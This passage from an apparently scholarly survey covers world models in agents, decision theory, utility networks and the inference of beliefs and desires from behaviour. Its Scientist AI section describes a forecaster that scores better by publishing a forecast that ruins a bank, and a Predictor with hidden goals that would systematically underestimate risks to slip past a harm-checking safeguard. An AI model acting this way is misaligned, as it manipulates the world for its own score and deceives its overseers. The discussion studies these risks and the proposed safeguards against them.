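If an agent can pursue goals of up to 101 steps and succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, we can recover a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. With goals of up to 10,001 steps and the same success rate, the error is at most 0.01. We recover the probability by offering the agent two incompatible ways to reach a goal and seeing which one it tries, since a competent agent will tend to try the one more likely to work.

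Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that care only about the immediate result of their next act need no such model. In simulations with 20 states and five possible acts, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The theorem requires the agent to see the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this requirement and covers less general agents.

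An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new environments. It can plan for a new goal using the probabilities of its actions' outcomes, without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Both theorems show that an agent's policy contains the same information as a model, but not that the agent stores the model in a recognizable form or uses it to plan.

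A system can have a causal model without being an agent. Richens and Everitt prove that one complete causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function on its variables. Someone who loves getting soaked can use the same weather network as someone who wants to stay dry, but will leave the umbrella at home when rain is likely. A system could therefore know as much about the world as any agent without having any desires.

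### A forecaster's stake in the world

A weather forecaster seems like a good example of a detached observer, because forecasts do not affect the weather. But many other forecasts affect the events they predict. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will collapse. If the figure is 50% or less, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of collapsing. If it is higher, they withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. A published forecast of either 10% or 99% would therefore be correct. We call such forecasts fixed points.

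A common way to score forecasts is to take the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and publishing 10% has an expected score of 0.09, while publishing 99% has an expected score of 0.0099. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would therefore do better to publish 99% and ruin the bank, even if it has no preference about banks, because a more predictable world improves its score.

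By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a forecaster trained for accuracy is an agent, at least when considered together with its training. One of their examples is the part of a learning system that predicts rewards and is scored on how closely its predictions match them. Their procedure classifies the prediction as a decision and the score as a utility. A forecaster can therefore have a goal even if its forecasts affect nothing but its score. This goal is dangerous mainly when the forecaster can improve its score by changing the world.

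### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build powerful AI systems without this incentive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduces their "Scientist AI" and divides agency into three properties: intelligence, affordances (the ability to act) and goal-directedness. The design is meant to keep the intelligence, greatly reduce the affordances, and eliminate the goals. It should output only the best available estimate of a conditional probability. Proposed uses include speeding up research and checking the actions of other AI systems.

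*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of the argument. Its central component, the Predictor, is "disinterested" in the sense that it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

A system trained to imitate human writing may also imitate human goals, including self-preservation. The Predictor's training data would instead record most statements as things that someone said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company announcing that its product is safe. The Predictor would treat the announcement as evidence and assign a probability to whether the product is actually safe. Similarly, it would try to explain a person's expression of a desire rather than imitate it.

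The second safeguard is "consequence-invariant" training, which depends only on the prior and a fixed dataset. In the bank example, the Predictor would learn from records of past banks, which no new forecast can change, so causing a collapse could not improve its score. Developers could use the results of published forecasts only as data for a later training run, and could not choose between versions of the Predictor by how well they performed after release. This rule is demanding because people normally keep whichever version works best in practice.

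The Predictor can still consider the effects of forecasts. It treats publication as an intervention and predicts a 10% chance of collapse if the published figure is 10%, and 99% if it is 99%. Separate code, which people can inspect, chooses between these fixed points by explicit rules, such as preferring the safer one. Sometimes there is no fixed point, as when a forecast of heavy traffic may persuade drivers to stay at home, while a forecast of light traffic brings them all out. The code could then choose the forecast closest to being correct.

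Choosing 10% over 99% because it is safer requires a preference. The design moves this preference out of the Predictor and into the surrounding code, where people can examine it. This seems like an improvement, but the system as a whole is no longer a detached observer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not stop people from using the Predictor as part of an agent.

They also consider the objection that training might accidentally produce a Predictor with hidden goals. Before the system releases an answer, it would ask the Predictor how likely the answer is to cause specified harms, and withhold it if the risk is too high compared with giving no answer. A Predictor with a harmful goal would therefore have to underestimate risks consistently across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such coordinated errors are rare, and prove that

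probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest proportion of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favors some over others, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this proportion. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the safety case depends on whether both are small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think they are but measure neither. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences. But a network that predicts deceptive people well already contains much of what it would need to deceive, so deception may be easier to reach by accident than a comparison with random errors suggests.

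Another objection is that the Predictor might encode information that its outputs leave out. The design includes an Explainer, which proposes hypotheses in ordinary language for the Predictor to evaluate, and training penalizes explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with one another. Bengio and colleagues concede that this does not reveal information that the system cannot express in words.

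Their argument also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, a manipulated prior or dataset, and interactions between several Predictors. They specify what converting the data must achieve but provide no algorithm for doing so. *AI Safety* treats the proposal as one layer of protection that needs other, partly independent controls, which seems sensible given how much remains unproven.

### Preferences over one's own beliefs

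Even an observer that cannot affect the outside world may have a stake in what it believes. People sometimes hold on to a belief because it is comforting or because their friends share it. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, model this by extending active inference, so that an agent has preferences over its own beliefs as well as its observations. After an observation o, the agent adopts the beliefs Q that maximise

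(how pleasant Q is) + α × Σ Q(s) ln P(o | s) − λ × D[Q ‖ P].

The middle term rewards beliefs that explain the observation, and α determines how much the agent cares about this. The last term is the cost of moving away from the prior P, and λ determines how high the cost is. If all beliefs are equally pleasant and α and λ are both 1, the result is Bayes' rule. If the pleasantness of Q is the average of some value u(s) over the states, the best beliefs are proportional to

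P(s) × P(o | s)^(α/λ) × e^(u(s)/λ).

Suppose the umbrella's owner likes believing that it will stay dry, so that u is 1 for dry weather and 0 for rain, while α and λ are still 1. Their credence in rain is then 56% instead of 77% after a bad forecast, and 14% instead of 30% with no forecast. The 14% figure is below the 22% at which the umbrella becomes worthwhile, so without a forecast they leave it at home and lose 7 units of expected utility.

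Hyland and Albarracin simulated agents of this kind. When the penalty for changing beliefs was small, an agent preferred evidence for what it wanted to believe, even if that evidence required a larger change. When the penalty was large, it preferred the evidence that required less change. Two agents with the same prior and evidence but opposite wishes ended up with quite different beliefs when both α and λ were low. These results resemble confirmation bias and political polarisation, but Hyland and Albarracin have not yet tested the model on people.

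One difficulty for such a test is that reluctance to change one's mind can look like wishful thinking. In the table below, the reluctant owner has no preferred belief but a λ of 2.

| Credence in rain | Bayes' rule | Wishful owner | Reluctant owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a bad forecast | 77% | 56% | 55% |
| After a good forecast | 9% | 3% | 17% |

After a bad forecast, the two owners are almost indistinguishable. After a good forecast, the wishful owner is more confident of dry weather than Bayes' rule justifies, while the reluctant owner is still less confident than they should be.

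## How far probabilities and utilities can trade places

A belief network splits a joint probability distribution into small tables that are multiplied together. The utility functions in the umbrella examples were single tables with an entry for every outcome, which is manageable for four outcomes but not for the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no variables. Utilities can often be split up too, though usually into parts that are added. We can often change an agent's probabilities and utilities together without changing any of its preferences, so we may not be able to work out its actual probabilities and utilities from its preferences alone.

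### Splitting a utility function into parts

*Graphical models for preference and utility*, which Bacchus and Grove (2013) first published in 1995, uses the example of a person who cares about health and wealth:

| | Wealthy | Not wealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 2 |
| Not healthy | 1 | 0 |

This person would rather be healthy whether or not they are wealthy, and wealthy whether or not they are healthy. Health and wealth are therefore "utility independent", meaning that preferences between gambles on one do not depend on the fixed value of the other.

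Additive independence is a stronger condition. It requires the person to care only about the probability of health and the probability of wealth, and not about whether the two go together. Suppose each has a probability of 1/2. If they are unrelated, the expected utility is (5 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 2. If they always occur together, it is (5 + 0) / 2 = 2.5, so this person fails the condition. If the 5 in the table were a 3, the expected utility would be 1.5 in both cases, and the utility would be the sum of 2 for health and 1 for wealth.

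The umbrella's owner fails even the weaker test, because they want the umbrella in rain and not in dry weather. But some variables become additively independent once we hold others fixed. Suppose the owner also chooses between the canteen and a picnic, and that a picnic adds 20 to their utility on a dry day and subtracts 20 on a rainy one. Then

U(weather, umbrella, lunch) = f(weather, umbrella) + g(weather, lunch),

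where f is the old umbrella table. If the owner takes the umbrella and has a picnic whatever the weather, their expected utility is 77 + (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20) = 85. If they toss one coin to decide about the umbrella and another to decide about lunch, it is 73.5 + 4 = 77.5. It would still be 77.5 if a single coin settled both, because how the umbrella and lunch go together doesn't matter once the weather is fixed.

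We can draw this as a graph with a link between lunch and weather and another between weather and umbrella. Bacchus and Grove prove that every utility function has a graph in which two sets of variables are additively independent given the rest exactly when no link joins one set to the other. The utility function is a sum with one term for each maximal group of variables that are all linked to one another. For ten yes-or-no variables linked in a chain, nine tables of four entries each replace the 1,024 utilities.

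The graph can miss some structure. If a utility function is a sum of one term for x and y, one for y and z, and one for x and z, the graph links all three variables, just as it would if the function could not be split at all. But if each variable has ten values, tables for the three terms need 300 numbers in total, while a single table for all three variables needs 1,000. Bacchus and Grove cover this case with *generalised* additive independence. This condition requires a person to be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities within each group of variables, where the groups may overlap. It holds exactly when the person's utility is a sum of one function per group. Bacchus and Grove doubt that anyone could easily recognise the condition directly.

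Sums also make expected utilities easier to calculate, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. We need only the probabilities within each group. If the groups match those that a belief network's algorithms already use, the calculation takes almost no extra work.

### Utilities that behave like probabilities

Conditional utility in this ordinary sense is not much like conditional probability. Shoham's 1997 paper *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (Shoham, 2013) contrasts two conditions on the utility John gets from beef: that the appetizer is salmon mousse, which is a fact about the meal, and that he is a vegetarian, which is a fact about what he wants.

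Conditioning on facts about what satisfies a person can follow the rules of probability. Shoham gives each source of satisfaction, or "factor", a weight between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1. For example, someone may care only about owning a Rolls-Royce (0.1), a Maserati (0.2) and a Ford (0.7). If we learn that British cars give them no pleasure, the Ford's weight rises to 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78, just as a probability would rise after we ruled out an alternative. A network can then represent the weights as a belief network represents probabilities, with purposes in place of causes. An arrow might run from a love of art to a desire to visit a museum, because the person wants to go for the sake of the art. The network does not represent whether they will go.

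However, factors can hold together, unlike states. A person can own both a Ford and a Maserati and enjoy each of them, but it cannot both rain and stay dry. Shoham points out that the elements into which we divide the world can generally be additive in probability or in utility, but not both. Pairing every state with every factor produces elements that are additive in both, but these pairs rarely have an intuitive meaning. Shoham (1997), in *A Symmetric View of Utilities and Probabilities*, shows that any ordinary pair of probability and utility functions fits into a structure with one probability distribution and one utility distribution. In the worst case, the number of factors in this structure grows in proportion to the number of states.

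*Expected Utility Networks*, a 1999 paper by La Mura and Shoham (2013), replaces sums with products. In its version of the health and wealth example, the utilities are 1 for neither, 2 for wealth alone, 3 for health alone and 6 for both. Wealth doubles the person's utility whether or not they are healthy, and health triples it whether or not they are wealthy, so the paper counts the two as independent.

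These numbers are Bacchus and Grove's plus 1, so they represent the same preferences. With them, the same person passes the product test but fails the sum test. If we add 2 instead, the utilities become 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the person fails the product test as well. Independence in this sense therefore depends on where we put the zero, which expected utility theory leaves arbitrary. To use these networks, a person has to judge how many *times* better one outcome is than another, which goes beyond ranking lotteries.

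Utilities that multiply combine well with probabilities. La Mura and Shoham prove that if two sets of variables are independent in both probability and utility, given a third set, they are also independent in expected utility. Two simpler agents could then make the decisions separately and do as well as one agent making them all. Independence in utility alone is not enough. A driver may not care which road they take for its own sake, but the choice matters if it affects when they arrive.

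Leonelli and Smith (2016), in *Directed expected utility networks*, object that this notion of conditional utility is non-standard and has no fast algorithms. They return to ordinary utility independence and draw two kinds of arrow between the same variables, solid ones for probability and dashed ones for utility. With no dashed arrow from health to wealth, the person's attitude to gambles on wealth is the same at every level of health. If h and w measure the value of the person's health and wealth on scales from 0 to 1, and there are no dashed arrows in either direction, Bacchus and Grove's table (divided by 5) becomes

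U = 0.4h + 0.2w + 0.4hw.

The last term is the extra value of having both, which a purely additive utility would leave out. Both kinds of arrow must follow the same order of variables, so that an algorithm can average out the variables one at a time, starting with the last. Leonelli and Smith wanted this flexibility for a system to help local authorities respond to food poverty, after discussions with users showed that additive utilities were "far from ideal". But this flexibility means that the number of terms can still double with every added variable.

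### The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

La Mura and Shoham also extend utility from complete outcomes to events, and find that the utility of an event is a ratio of two probability measures, one for value and one for belief. In Bolker's theorem, the desirability of an event A has a similar form, V(A) / P(A), where V(A) is the probability of A times its desirability.

We can draw each proposition A as an arrow from the origin of a graph that goes P(A) to the right and V(A) up. The arrow's slope is the proposition's desirability, so the agent prefers propositions whose arrows have greater slopes. When A and B are incompatible, placing their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "A or B", which is the desirability axiom. Stretching, tilting or rotating the whole graph preserves these sums. It also preserves the order of the slopes, and so the agent's preferences, as long as we don't flip the graph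 over and every arrow still points to the right.

Bolker proved that these are the only changes that leave all the preferences the same. As Broome states the result, the new measures must have the form

P′ = cV + dP and V′ = aV + bP,

where ad − bc is positive, every proposition other than a contradiction still has a positive probability, and the probabilities still sum to 1. If c is zero, only the zero point and unit of desirability change, as in any expected utility theory. If c is not zero, the probabilities change too.

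Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, give a version that is easy to calculate. Each possible outcome of an option, with probability p and utility u, gets the new values

p′ = (1 + u) × p / Σ (1 + u) × p and u′ = u / (1 + u).

Here are the results for the umbrella example, with the utilities divided by 100. The probabilities are those given the act.

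| Outcome | Probability | New probability | Utility | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, umbrella | 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.7 | 0.412 |
| Dry, umbrella | 0.7 | 0.712 | 0.8 | 0.444 |
| Rain, no umbrella | 0.3 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry, no umbrella | 0.7 | 0.824 | 1 | 0.5 |

The expected utility of taking the umbrella falls from 0.77 to 0.435, and that of leaving it falls from 0.70 to 0.412. The agent still takes the umbrella. The ranking of options never changes, because an option with expected utility x ends up with x / (1 + x), which rises whenever x does. Rosas and colleagues conclude that the two agents are "indistinguishable".

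New evidence does not distinguish the two agents either. If both hear a bad forecast and update by Bayes' rule, the first agent's credence in rain given that it takes the umbrella rises to 0.774 and the second's to 0.764. The first agent then assigns a value of 0.72 to taking the umbrella and 0.23 to leaving it, and the second assigns 0.42 and 0.18, so both prefer to take it. In both models the evidence changes the probabilities but not the utilities. Direction of fit can therefore show which function in each pair represents beliefs, but not which pair belongs to the agent.

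*Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) gives the example of Eve, who has already sent a paper to a journal and is waiting to hear whether it is accepted, rejected or returned for revision. She can still rank events by how much she would like to learn that they had happened. For example, she may hope that Alice rather than Bob is handling the paper, because Alice is more likely to accept it.

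Suppose Eve's probabilities for acceptance, revision and rejection are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and her utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0. The exchange changes the probabilities to 0.28, 0.52 and 0.21 and the utilities to 0.5, 0.33 and 0. Eve is now more optimistic, but going from revision to acceptance adds less utility than going from rejection to revision, although the two steps used to add the same amount. Samet and Schmeidler prove that all the pairs of probabilities and utilities that fit Eve's ranking lie along a single line, on which more optimism always goes with less "contentment", their term for how much the later improvements add compared with the earlier ones. Probabilities within each result do not change, so if Eve thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice handled the paper given that it is accepted, she thinks so in every version.

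The exchange can be extreme. If we replace 1 + u with 1 − 0.99u in both formulas, a dry day without an umbrella has a utility of 100, and no other outcome has a utility above 4. But the probability of dry weather without the umbrella falls to about 2%. Someone who would be overjoyed by such a day but hardly expects one therefore ranks the two options the same way as the original owner.

### Turning a utility into a probability

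Since expected utility is a sum of products, we can also swap probabilities and utilities completely. Rosas and colleagues note that we can divide non-negative utilities by their total and treat them as probabilities, provided we multiply the old probabilities by the same total and treat them as utilities. In the umbrella example the total is 2.5. The "probabilities" of the four outcomes, in the order of the table, become 0.28, 0.32, 0 and 0.4. The "utilities" of rain and dry weather with the umbrella become 0.75 and 1.75, so taking the umbrella is still worth 0.28 × 0.75 + 0.32 × 1.75 = 0.77. This exchange only switches the labels, and direction of fit is enough to switch them back, because a bad forecast now changes the "utilities" and leaves the "probabilities" as they were.

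A more useful method treats utility as the logarithm of a probability. Let

q = e^u / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the values of q sum to 1. Since u = ln q + ln Z, the expected utility of an option is

Σ p × u = Σ p × ln q + ln Z.

The first term on the right is the negative of the *cross-entropy* of p and q. Cross-entropy is the average length of the messages needed to report what happens, using a code designed for outcomes with the probabilities q. Such a code uses short messages for outcomes that q makes likely, which are the ones the agent wants. Since ln Z is the same for every option, maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the average message length.

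In the umbrella example, dividing the utilities by 10 gives the same q that served earlier as a prior preference in active inference. (Expected free energy also rewards uncertain outcomes, so it can rank options differently from cross-entropy.)

The logarithm turns products into sums, so a utility that is a sum of terms corresponds to a q that is a product of factors, one for each term. In the lunch example, umbrella and lunch are independent given the weather under q, so Bacchus and Grove's graph for the utility also works as a graph for a probability distribution.

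However, q functions as a desire, like any prior preference, rather than as an expectation about what will happen. If we divide the utilities by 20 instead of 10, the value of q for a dry day without an umbrella falls from 0.84 to 0.63, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Rosas and colleagues also consider agents that do not take an ordinary average. Suppose someone judges each option by the average utility of its worse half. For the umbrella, that half is the 30% chance of rain plus 20 of the 70 percentage points of dry weather, which gives (0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 80) / 0.5 = 74. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 40. Someone who takes ordinary averages but thinks rain is 60% likely would get the same two values, so a pessimistic way of averaging can look like a pessimistic belief. But if the same person could bet on rain, the worse half of the bet would be entirely dry weather, and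 they would act as if rain were impossible. The apparent probability of rain changes with what is at stake, so a second kind of choice is enough to show that the pessimism comes from the averaging.

### Adding conditions to fix the probabilities

In the rotated umbrella model, the probability of rain oddly depends on whether the person takes the umbrella. It is 0.29 if they do and 0.18 if they do not, whereas the original figure was 0.3 in both cases. This rotation is impossible if we require the weather to be independent of the act.

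So is every other. Replacing 1 + u with 1 + cu, for any number c, keeps the weather independent of the act only if

(1 + 0.7c)² = 1 + 0.77c.

The solutions are c = 0, which changes nothing, and c = −9/7, which would give a dry day without an umbrella a negative probability. So in this example, one judgment of independence is enough to determine the probabilities. But this judgment is itself a belief, so we have recovered the person's beliefs only by assuming one of them. Imposing the condition would also be a mistake in cases like the parasite and the kitten, where an act is evidence about the state of the world.

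The exchange also depends on valuing acts evidentially, by conditioning on them. Suppose the chance of rain is only 0.2, and the person is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it. Leaving it is better, by 0.80 to 0.78, and remains better in the rotated model if we condition on each act. But a causal agent would use the rotated model's overall probability of rain, 0.15, for both acts. Taking the umbrella is then worth 0.440 and leaving it 0.425, so the causal agent would take it. Agents that treat their acts as interventions therefore cannot exchange probabilities and utilities as freely.

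Savage, and von Neumann and Morgenstern, obtained tighter results by requiring more preferences. The original owner is indifferent between a dry day with an umbrella and a lottery with an 80% chance of a dry day without one and a 20% chance of being caught in the rain. In the rotated model, the sure outcome has a utility of 0.444, but the lottery is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The rotated agent would be indifferent only if it believed the lottery's chance of a dry day was 89% instead of 80%, and a different prize would require a different figure. If the agent accepts the stated chances, we can rule out the rotation.

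Broome, following Bolker and Jeffrey, says this is why other theories determine probabilities more precisely. Jeffrey avoided impossible lotteries like this one, but as a result his theory does not fix most probabilities uniquely. A proposition that is neither good nor bad news, such as the result of a coin toss on which nothing depends, still has a unique probability because every rotation leaves it unchanged.

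Jeffrey's theory needs no extra preferences only when desirability has no upper or lower bound. Any rotation would then make some probability zero or negative, so only the zero point and unit of desirability are free. This is nearly the reverse of Savage's theory, where probabilities are unique although utility must be bounded above and below. But the condition is hard to apply, because Broome knows of no intuitive description of the preferences that satisfy it.

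Samet and Schmeidler fix the probabilities by considering several acts. Most importantly, they require Eve to find the same events more likely than others whichever journal she has submitted to. They also require the same events to be negligible under every act, and her ranking of two events to stay the same under any two acts that have the same consequences throughout both events. With a large enough set of acts, exactly one probability function fits all her rankings, together with a utility function that is unique in the usual sense. The first requirement is close to requiring that the weather be independent of the umbrella, and it is just as reasonable when the choice of act provides no information.

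### Utilities that depend on the state

Even independence is not enough if the value of a consequence can differ from one state to another. In Savage's formula, each state contributes its probability times a utility. We can therefore double the probability of a state and halve all the utilities in it without affecting any choice. For example, the following table makes rain twice as likely as before:

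| | Rain (0.6) | Dry (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 35 | 140 | 77 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 175 | 70 |

The probability of rain is 0.6 whatever the person does, and both expected utilities are the same as in the original table. Any other probability between 0 and 1 would work too, with suitable changes to the utilities.

Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function only among representations in which each consequence has the same utility in every state. His postulates cannot guarantee that a person's actual utilities are like this. Suppose a football fan thinks their team has a 40% chance of winning, and would enjoy money much less after a defeat. A small cash prize is worth 10 to the fan if the team wins and 4 if it loses. Staking the prize on a win is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, and staking it on a loss is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so the fan prefers to stake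 it on a win. By Savage's definition, the fan therefore considers a win more likely than a loss. If defeat reduces the value of everything else in the same proportion, the fan satisfies all of Savage's postulates, and the theorem assigns a probability of 4 / 6.4, or about 63%, to a win.

The problem does not violate the third postulate, because the fan still prefers more money to less after a defeat. The postulate requires consequences to keep the same order in every state, but it allows the differences in utility between them to vary.

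Savage could reply, as he did about the bathing suit, that money is not a proper consequence, and that "a prize after a defeat" and "a prize after a win" are different consequences. But then we can no longer tell from the fan's choices how the two compare, unless the fan also has preferences about receiving a prize-after-a-defeat when the team has won. The umbrella problem raises the same difficulty, because its four consequences already mention the weather. To compare utilities in rain with utilities in dry weather, Savage needs the impossible acts that have caused trouble for his theory.

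Finance deliberately uses this freedom. Suppose a boom and a recession are equally likely, and investors value an extra dollar twice as much in a recession. Ignoring interest, they will pay about 67 cents for an asset that pays a dollar in a recession and 33 cents for one that pays a dollar in a boom. Analysts can treat these prices as "risk-neutral" probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, then value other assets as if a dollar were worth the same in both states. Someone who sees only the prices cannot tell whether investors think a recession is more likely or value an extra dollar more in one.

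### Whether the two are inseparable

The results show that a ranking of propositions may not contain enough information to separate probability from utility, and that Savage's larger set of preferences separates them only with an assumption about how consequences keep their value. Some readers of Jeffrey and Bolker go too far in inferring that the two are aspects of one thing, divided only by convention. Beliefs have uses besides ranking options, and the exchanges preserve preferences but not the accuracy of forecasts. If it rains on 30% of the days when the owner carries an umbrella and 30% of the days when they do not, forecasts of 30% in both cases are accurate, while forecasts of 29% and 18% are not. A long record of the fan's team would support 40% over 63% in the same way.

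A defender of inseparability could correctly answer that an agent need not hold the accurate probabilities. To conclude that the owner believes the probability is 30%, we have to assume that the owner's beliefs at least roughly follow the record, or that the owner reports them honestly. Joyce's theory instead starts with comparisons of likelihood as well as preferences. None of these approaches derives beliefs from preferences alone. This seems reasonable, because Meacham and Weisberg's objections had already made such a derivation doubtful for other reasons.

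The remaining freedom matters most when we compare people. Broome considers a society whose preferences are coherent and never go against a unanimous preference of its members. He shows that, if the members' preferences are minimally independent of one another, the society's utility can be the sum of the members' utilities exactly when permissible changes can make everyone's probabilities agree. Two people may report different probabilities and still satisfy this condition, since one set of numbers may be a rotation of the other. Their preferences would then not determine whether they disagree about the facts or about how good the outcomes are.

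## Whether beliefs and utilities can be recovered from behaviour

Choices alone may not settle what someone believes and wants, yet people infer each other's beliefs and desires every day and are often right. To do so, they make assumptions about what others usually want, what others are likely to know and, above all, that others choose fairly sensibly. With similar assumptions, an observer can use a decision model in reverse to infer beliefs and desires from actions.

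### Running a decision model backwards

The method is Bayes' rule, with beliefs and desires as the hypothesis and an act as the evidence:

P(beliefs, desires | act) ∝ P(act | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the observer's prior, and the one before it comes from decision theory. The simplest assumption is that the agent always picks the act with the highest expected utility by its own lights. Real agents make mistakes, so observers often use a softer rule that only makes better acts more likely:

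P(act) = e^(α × EU(act)) / Σ e^(α × EU(each available act)).

Here α measures how sensitive the agent is to expected utility. An agent with zero α chooses at random, and one with a very high α almost always chooses the best act. If we put the umbrella utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, taking the umbrella is better by 0.07. The owner then takes it 67% of the time with an α of 10 and 97% of the time with an α of 50.

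Suppose a neighbor sees someone leave home with an umbrella. Half the people on the street have the usual utilities and take an umbrella when their credence in rain is above 22%. The other half hate carrying one, so a dry day with an umbrella is worth 20 to them instead of 80, and they take one only when their credence is above 53%. Half of each group have heard the forecast, and everyone chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

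| What the person heard | Probability | Credence in rain | Usual utilities | Hates carrying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad forecast | 0.155 | 0.77 | Takes it | Takes it |
| Good forecast | 0.345 | 0.09 | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.3 | Takes it | Leaves it |

Only three of the six combinations fit what the neighbor saw. By Bayes' rule, the neighbor should be 81% confident that the person has the usual utilities and 38% confident that they heard a bad forecast. The probability of rain rises from 30% to 48%. Learning about the person's desires can also change the neighbor's estimate of the weather. If the neighbor then learns that this person hates carrying umbrellas, only a bad forecast can explain the act, and the probability of rain rises to 77%.

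*Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller 2013, first published in 2000) gave an early algorithm for drawing inferences from an agent's acts. Designers of belief networks had often asked an expert how likely an agent was to take each act. Milch and Koller instead modelled the agent's problem as an influence diagram, assumed that the agent would solve it correctly, and converted the result into a belief network, where the act could be used as evidence like any other observation. In their example, Iraq buys anthrax. The United States is vaccinating its troops but has never run controlled studies of the vaccine, whereas Iraq may have tested it. The purchase is evidence that the vaccine fails, because an attack makes more sense if it does.

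Milch and Koller also assumed that all agents start with the same probabilities, so their beliefs differ only because they have observed different things. This makes the inference much easier, because the observer only has to work out what each agent has seen. It also means two agents with the same evidence can never disagree, so the observer has to attribute any remaining difference in their behavior to their preferences.

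The assumption that agents choose correctly can also fail. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) lets the observer be uncertain about how an agent decides. Each node in the network is an influence diagram representing one way the agent might be thinking. In one example, Alice manages a baseball team and can order a runner to steal a base. If she and the opposing manager, Bob, both played optimally, she would order a steal 20% of the time when her team was ahead. But experts have publicly advised her to steal, and Bob thinks there is a 70% chance that she will follow their advice to avoid blame. He should therefore expect a steal at least 70% of the time.

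Gal and Pfeffer distinguish what an agent ought to do, given its beliefs, from what others expect it to do. One of their networks beat the top programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition without knowing their strategies in advance. But if an agent may be following others' expectations, its actions reveal less about what it wants. In their baseball example, the manager Alice may tell a runner to steal a base only because experts recommend it.

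### How people do it

In *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested whether people reason in this way. Their participants watched simple animations of a hungry student walking around a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. Three kinds of truck (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) could park there, so at least one was always missing. A building could hide the far spot from the student.

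In the most telling case, the student walks past the Korean truck, goes around the building, sees a Lebanese truck, and turns back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there. The path would otherwise be a pointless detour, so they infer both a desire for something that never appears and a false, or at least hopeful, belief.

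Sixteen participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had believed about the far spot before seeing it. The Bayesian model inferred both by finding the combinations of beliefs and desires that would make the student's path sensible. Its answers correlated at 0.90 with people's average ratings of desires and at 0.76 with their ratings of beliefs. A version that assumed the student knew from the start which trucks were there did much worse, especially on beliefs.

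This is good evidence that people treat beliefs and desires as separate causes of behavior and infer them jointly, but it doesn't test whether their inferences are correct, because the student was a cartoon character with no real beliefs or desires to compare them with.

### Recovering both from simulated walks

Inferences about beliefs and preferences can be checked in a simulation, where the true ones are known. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that walk to one of 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat. Each agent has fixed preferences. Every place is open, but an agent may falsely believe that up to five are closed. If it believes the place it wants to visit is closed, it goes to another in the same category.

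Doering and colleagues trained a neural network on 2,040 walks by 15 agents. The network estimates an agent's preferences from ten earlier walks and its beliefs by comparing these with five recent ones. It then predicts the destination from these two estimates and the path so far. Halfway through a walk, it picked the right destination 36% of the time, compared with about 4% for a random guess. By the end it was right 56% of the time, and it did as well on agents it was not trained on. A Bayesian observer given a correct model of how the agents move was right 35% of the time halfway through and 93% at the end.

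The network was much better at inferring desires than beliefs. It correctly classified 76% of places as believed open or believed closed, but mainly because most were believed open. For places the agent believed closed, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was only 33%. A version without a belief component predicted destinations about equally well.

The network represents preferences and beliefs separately, so Doering and colleagues could edit one and keep the other. When they replaced an agent's estimated preferences with a preference for another category, the predicted probability of that category rose by an average of 13 to 35 percentage points. Marking the real destination as closed made the network less likely to predict it.

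However, the separation comes from the design, because Doering and colleagues trained each component on the true answers from the simulation. They do not claim that behavior alone would reveal those answers. Their method also depends on preferences staying fixed. If an agent stops visiting a favorite café, the network can infer that the agent thinks the café is closed. If preferences could change, the agent might instead have stopped liking the coffee.

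### When the agent's rationality is unknown

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how much inferring preferences from behaviour depends on assuming that agents choose sensibly. They describe an agent by a reward function, which serves as a utility function, and a "planner", which turns a reward function into a policy. A perfectly rational agent's planner always finds the best policy. Other planners represent biases and mistakes.

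An observer who knows the whole policy, and so what the agent would do in every situation, still cannot work out the two parts. For any reward function there is some planner that produces the observed policy. Here are three explanations of why the umbrella's owner takes it after a bad forecast and leaves it after a good one:

- They have the usual utilities and choose the act with the highest expected utility.
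- They have the opposite utilities and choose the act with the lowest expected utility.
- They don't care about the weather at all, but a bad forecast makes them pick up an umbrella by reflex.

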